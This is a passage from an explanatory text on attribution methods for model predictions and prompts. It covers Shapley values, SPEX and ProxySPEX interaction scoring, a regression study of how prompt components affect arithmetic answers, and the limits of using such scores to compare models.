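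A loan model with income as its only feature shows why a score doesn't determine how the model's output changes near the input. Suppose the applicant earns $50,000 and the baseline is an income of zero. Two models both approve the loan with a probability of 0.6 at either income, so completeness requires a score of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for both. But between $45,000 and $55,000, the probability could rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in one model and fall from 0.7 to 0.5 in the other. Changing the output at the baseline could produce any other possible score without changing the outputs near $50,000. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

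The theorem rests on two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some baseline inputs lie outside the range in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few distinct values.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

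The theorem doesn't apply directly to masks, because a mask can only keep or remove a unit, which gives the unit just two values. The refund and flag rules show a similar limit for masks, because their Shapley vectors are identical. The theorem is more relevant to a question such as how the output would change if another word replaced "good", because that position can hold thousands of different words.

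The result is also a worst case, so it leaves open whether the scores work well on models that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used the scores to infer the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The study included no text, and its version of LIME added small random numbers to the features instead of removing units.

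The same paper shows that direct testing can succeed. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing one feature within a certain range ever changes the output by at least 0.01. If the output can't change too abruptly, an effect of that size must be visible over a stretch of the range. If this stretch covers 40% of the range, five random queries have a 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% chance of hitting it. Varying many features together takes far more queries, about 20,000 in an example with ten features.

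Answering a specific question about a prompt can take far fewer model runs than computing the scores. For example, testing whether any of five rewordings would reverse a refund decision takes six prompts (the original and the five rewordings), plus repeats if the responses are random.

### The objection to Shapley values as explanations

Kumar and colleagues object even to exact Shapley values. These values divide the difference between the output and a reference, such as the output for an empty prompt, among the parts of the input. But people who ask for an explanation usually have a different comparison in mind. For example, a customer wants to know why the shop refused a refund instead of granting it, not how the model responds to an empty message.

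The division can also be uninformative when features interact. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. If two features have the values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets a score of 0.5, although one value is 100 times as large as the other.

Kumar and colleagues also question additivity, a condition in the classic version of the uniqueness theorem. It requires that when two target scores are added, each unit's score for the total equals the sum of its scores for the two. Without this condition, a method could give the same score to every unit that has any effect, which would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for the mixed refund rule. They see little meaning in adding two target scores. For language models, however, the sum can be meaningful, because the log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

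They also cite discouraging evidence about users. In one study, many data scientists misunderstood what the SHAP software showed but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply to the part of this critique that concerns marginal and conditional expectations. They argue that either can be useful, depending on the question. Marginal expectations are "true to the model" because they credit only the features the model uses, while conditional expectations are "true to the data" because they spread credit among correlated features.

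To support this, they trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They then replaced each applicant's features with average values, starting with the highest-scoring one. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal scores than by conditional scores. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' response to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional scores recovered more of those 40 genes.

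The loan result is almost true by definition, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in the output when the feature's average replaces its value. Chen and colleagues give good reasons for matching the removal rule to the question, but they don't answer the objection about interactions, because both experiments explained linear models, where features don't interact. That objection matters less if one uses the scores only to choose which edits to test.

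### Scoring combinations of words

One response to the problem of interactions is to score groups of units as well as single ones. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise depends on the two together. With invented numbers, suppose the log-odds of "positive" depend on which of these two words remain:

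| Words kept | Log-odds |
|:---|:---:|
| Neither | 1 |
| "never" | −1 |
| "fails" | −2 |
| Both | 3 |

The Shapley values are 1.5 for "never" and 0.5 for "fails", yet each word lowers the log-odds when it appears without the other.

SPEX represents the target score by a Fourier transform for masks, which has one coefficient per group of units. To predict the score for a mask, one adds each group's coefficient if the mask keeps an even number of the group's units and subtracts it if the number is odd. Here the coefficients are 0.25 for the constant, −0.75 for "never", −0.25 for "fails" and 1.75 for the pair. For the full sentence, the total is 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 1.75 = 3. The pair has the largest coefficient, so a short explanation would include it.

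The important groups are hard to find because a prompt with 100 units has about 79 million groups of up to five. SPEX assumes that only a few groups matter and chooses its masks using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. On long inputs, it predicted the output for random masks up to 20% better than single-unit scores did. It handled inputs of about 1,000 units, compared with about 20 for earlier methods of scoring interactions.

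Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake GPT-4o mini made on a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The model had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever", and wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem. Testing this explanation would require new prompts, for example with a cart instead of a trolley.

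SPEX needs about 20,000 queries for 100 units. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It uses the observation that when a large group has an important coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. The method fits a set of decision trees to the masked outputs, because trees capture such nested patterns easily, and then extracts the coefficients from the trees. The experiments used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n masks for n units, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 units.

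The method works less well when interactions aren't nested. For example, if a model flags messages that contain exactly one of two phrases, the pair has a large coefficient but neither phrase has one of its own. The explanations can also be long. On two tasks, Butler and colleagues needed about 200 coefficients to match the accuracy of the full set. They also acknowledge that interactions are harder to read than single scores.

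The evidence for both methods has limits too. The main test uses masks that remove about half of the units, so it is weak evidence about the effect of small edits to the full prompt. Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX's groups with sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that these annotations are a flat list. They can therefore confirm which pieces of text matter, but not how the pieces combine.

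If one suspects that a few particular words interact, scoring the pairs among them is usually enough. SPEX and ProxySPEX make sense when one has no idea which words might interact and can easily run many queries.

### "The model will do the same on other prompts"

A word's score from one prompt can't support a general claim about how the model treats that word. For example, "cold" may count against a restaurant in "The soup was cold" and in its favour in "The beer was cold".

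In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) apply the same kind of linear fit to many prompts at once. They asked Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B to complete "3+2=". Before this query, they inserted either one of seven short texts (mostly instructions) or no text, along with any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. This produced 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts.

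The target score was the probability of "5" after each prompt, divided by its probability after the bare query. A coefficient of 0.1 therefore means that, on average, a component raised the probability by a tenth of its value for the bare query. The table shows some of the coefficients:

| Component | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|:---|:---:|:---:|
| Constant | 1.604 | 3.324 |
| "Pretend you're a math expert." | 0.045 | −3.057 |
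| "To do addition, add the two numbers." | 0.176 | 0.130 |
| "To do addition, subtract the two numbers." | 0.134 | 0.069 |
| "2+3=5" | 0.228 | 0.127 |
| "1+4=5" | 0.111 | 0.343 |
| "4+3=5" | −0.093 | −0.085 |
| "1+3=2" | −0.450 | −0.745 |
| "2+2=3" | −0.586 | −0.144 |

All five wrong examples lowered the probability of the correct answer in both models. Telling the models to subtract raised it slightly, and in Mistral-7B it did so almost as much as the correct instruction. Each coefficient is an average over thousands of contexts, so it is much better evidence of a component's typical effect than a score from a single prompt.

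The linear fit accounted for 72% of the variation in Mistral-7B and 76% in GPT-OSS-20B. Adding interactions among up to four examples raised these figures to about 85% and 80%. Many of the interactions between two wrong examples were positive, so a second wrong example often did less damage than the first.

The surrogate fits the bare query poorly. The target score for that query is 1 by definition, while the constants are 1.604 and 3.324. For GPT-OSS-20B, the surrogate predicts a probability of 0.73, but the true value is 0.22. Lauziere and colleagues found that the coefficients correlated with Shapley values at 0.97 and 0.997. The coefficients and Shapley values summarise the same outputs, so their agreement doesn't show that the results extend to other prompts.

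All 8,192 prompts also end in the same query, whose answer is "5". Of the wrong examples, "4+3=5" did the least damage in both models, and "2+3=5" helped Mistral-7B the most. The models may partly have copied the "5" instead of learning from the arithmetic, though the most helpful example for GPT-OSS-20B was "0+1=1", which contains no "5". Queries with other answers would help distinguish copying from learning.

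To support a claim about a kind of prompt, one needs to make the same edit to each prompt in a random sample of that kind. Suppose deleting "receipt attached" reverses the decision in 30 of 100 randomly chosen refund requests. If the decisions are deterministic, the deletion would probably reverse the decision in about 21% to 39% of all such requests.

### "These two models work alike"

Similar score vectors don't establish that two models use their prompts in the same way. In the arithmetic study, the coefficients for the ten examples correlated at 0.71 between the two models, but those for the other seven components correlated at only 0.21. One of those seven, "Pretend you're a math expert.", lowered GPT-OSS-20B's probability of answering "5" by about 0.67 on average and hardly affected Mistral-7B's. Someone who had scored only the examples would have missed this difference and might have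 concluded that the models used their prompts in much the same way.

Different scores also don't show that two models behave differently. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that two models can behave identically throughout the range a user cares about and still get different scores, because they differ at the baseline. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) notes that a single model can get different Shapley values under different removal rules. A more direct way to compare two models is to send both the same edited prompts and count how often their answers change in the same way.
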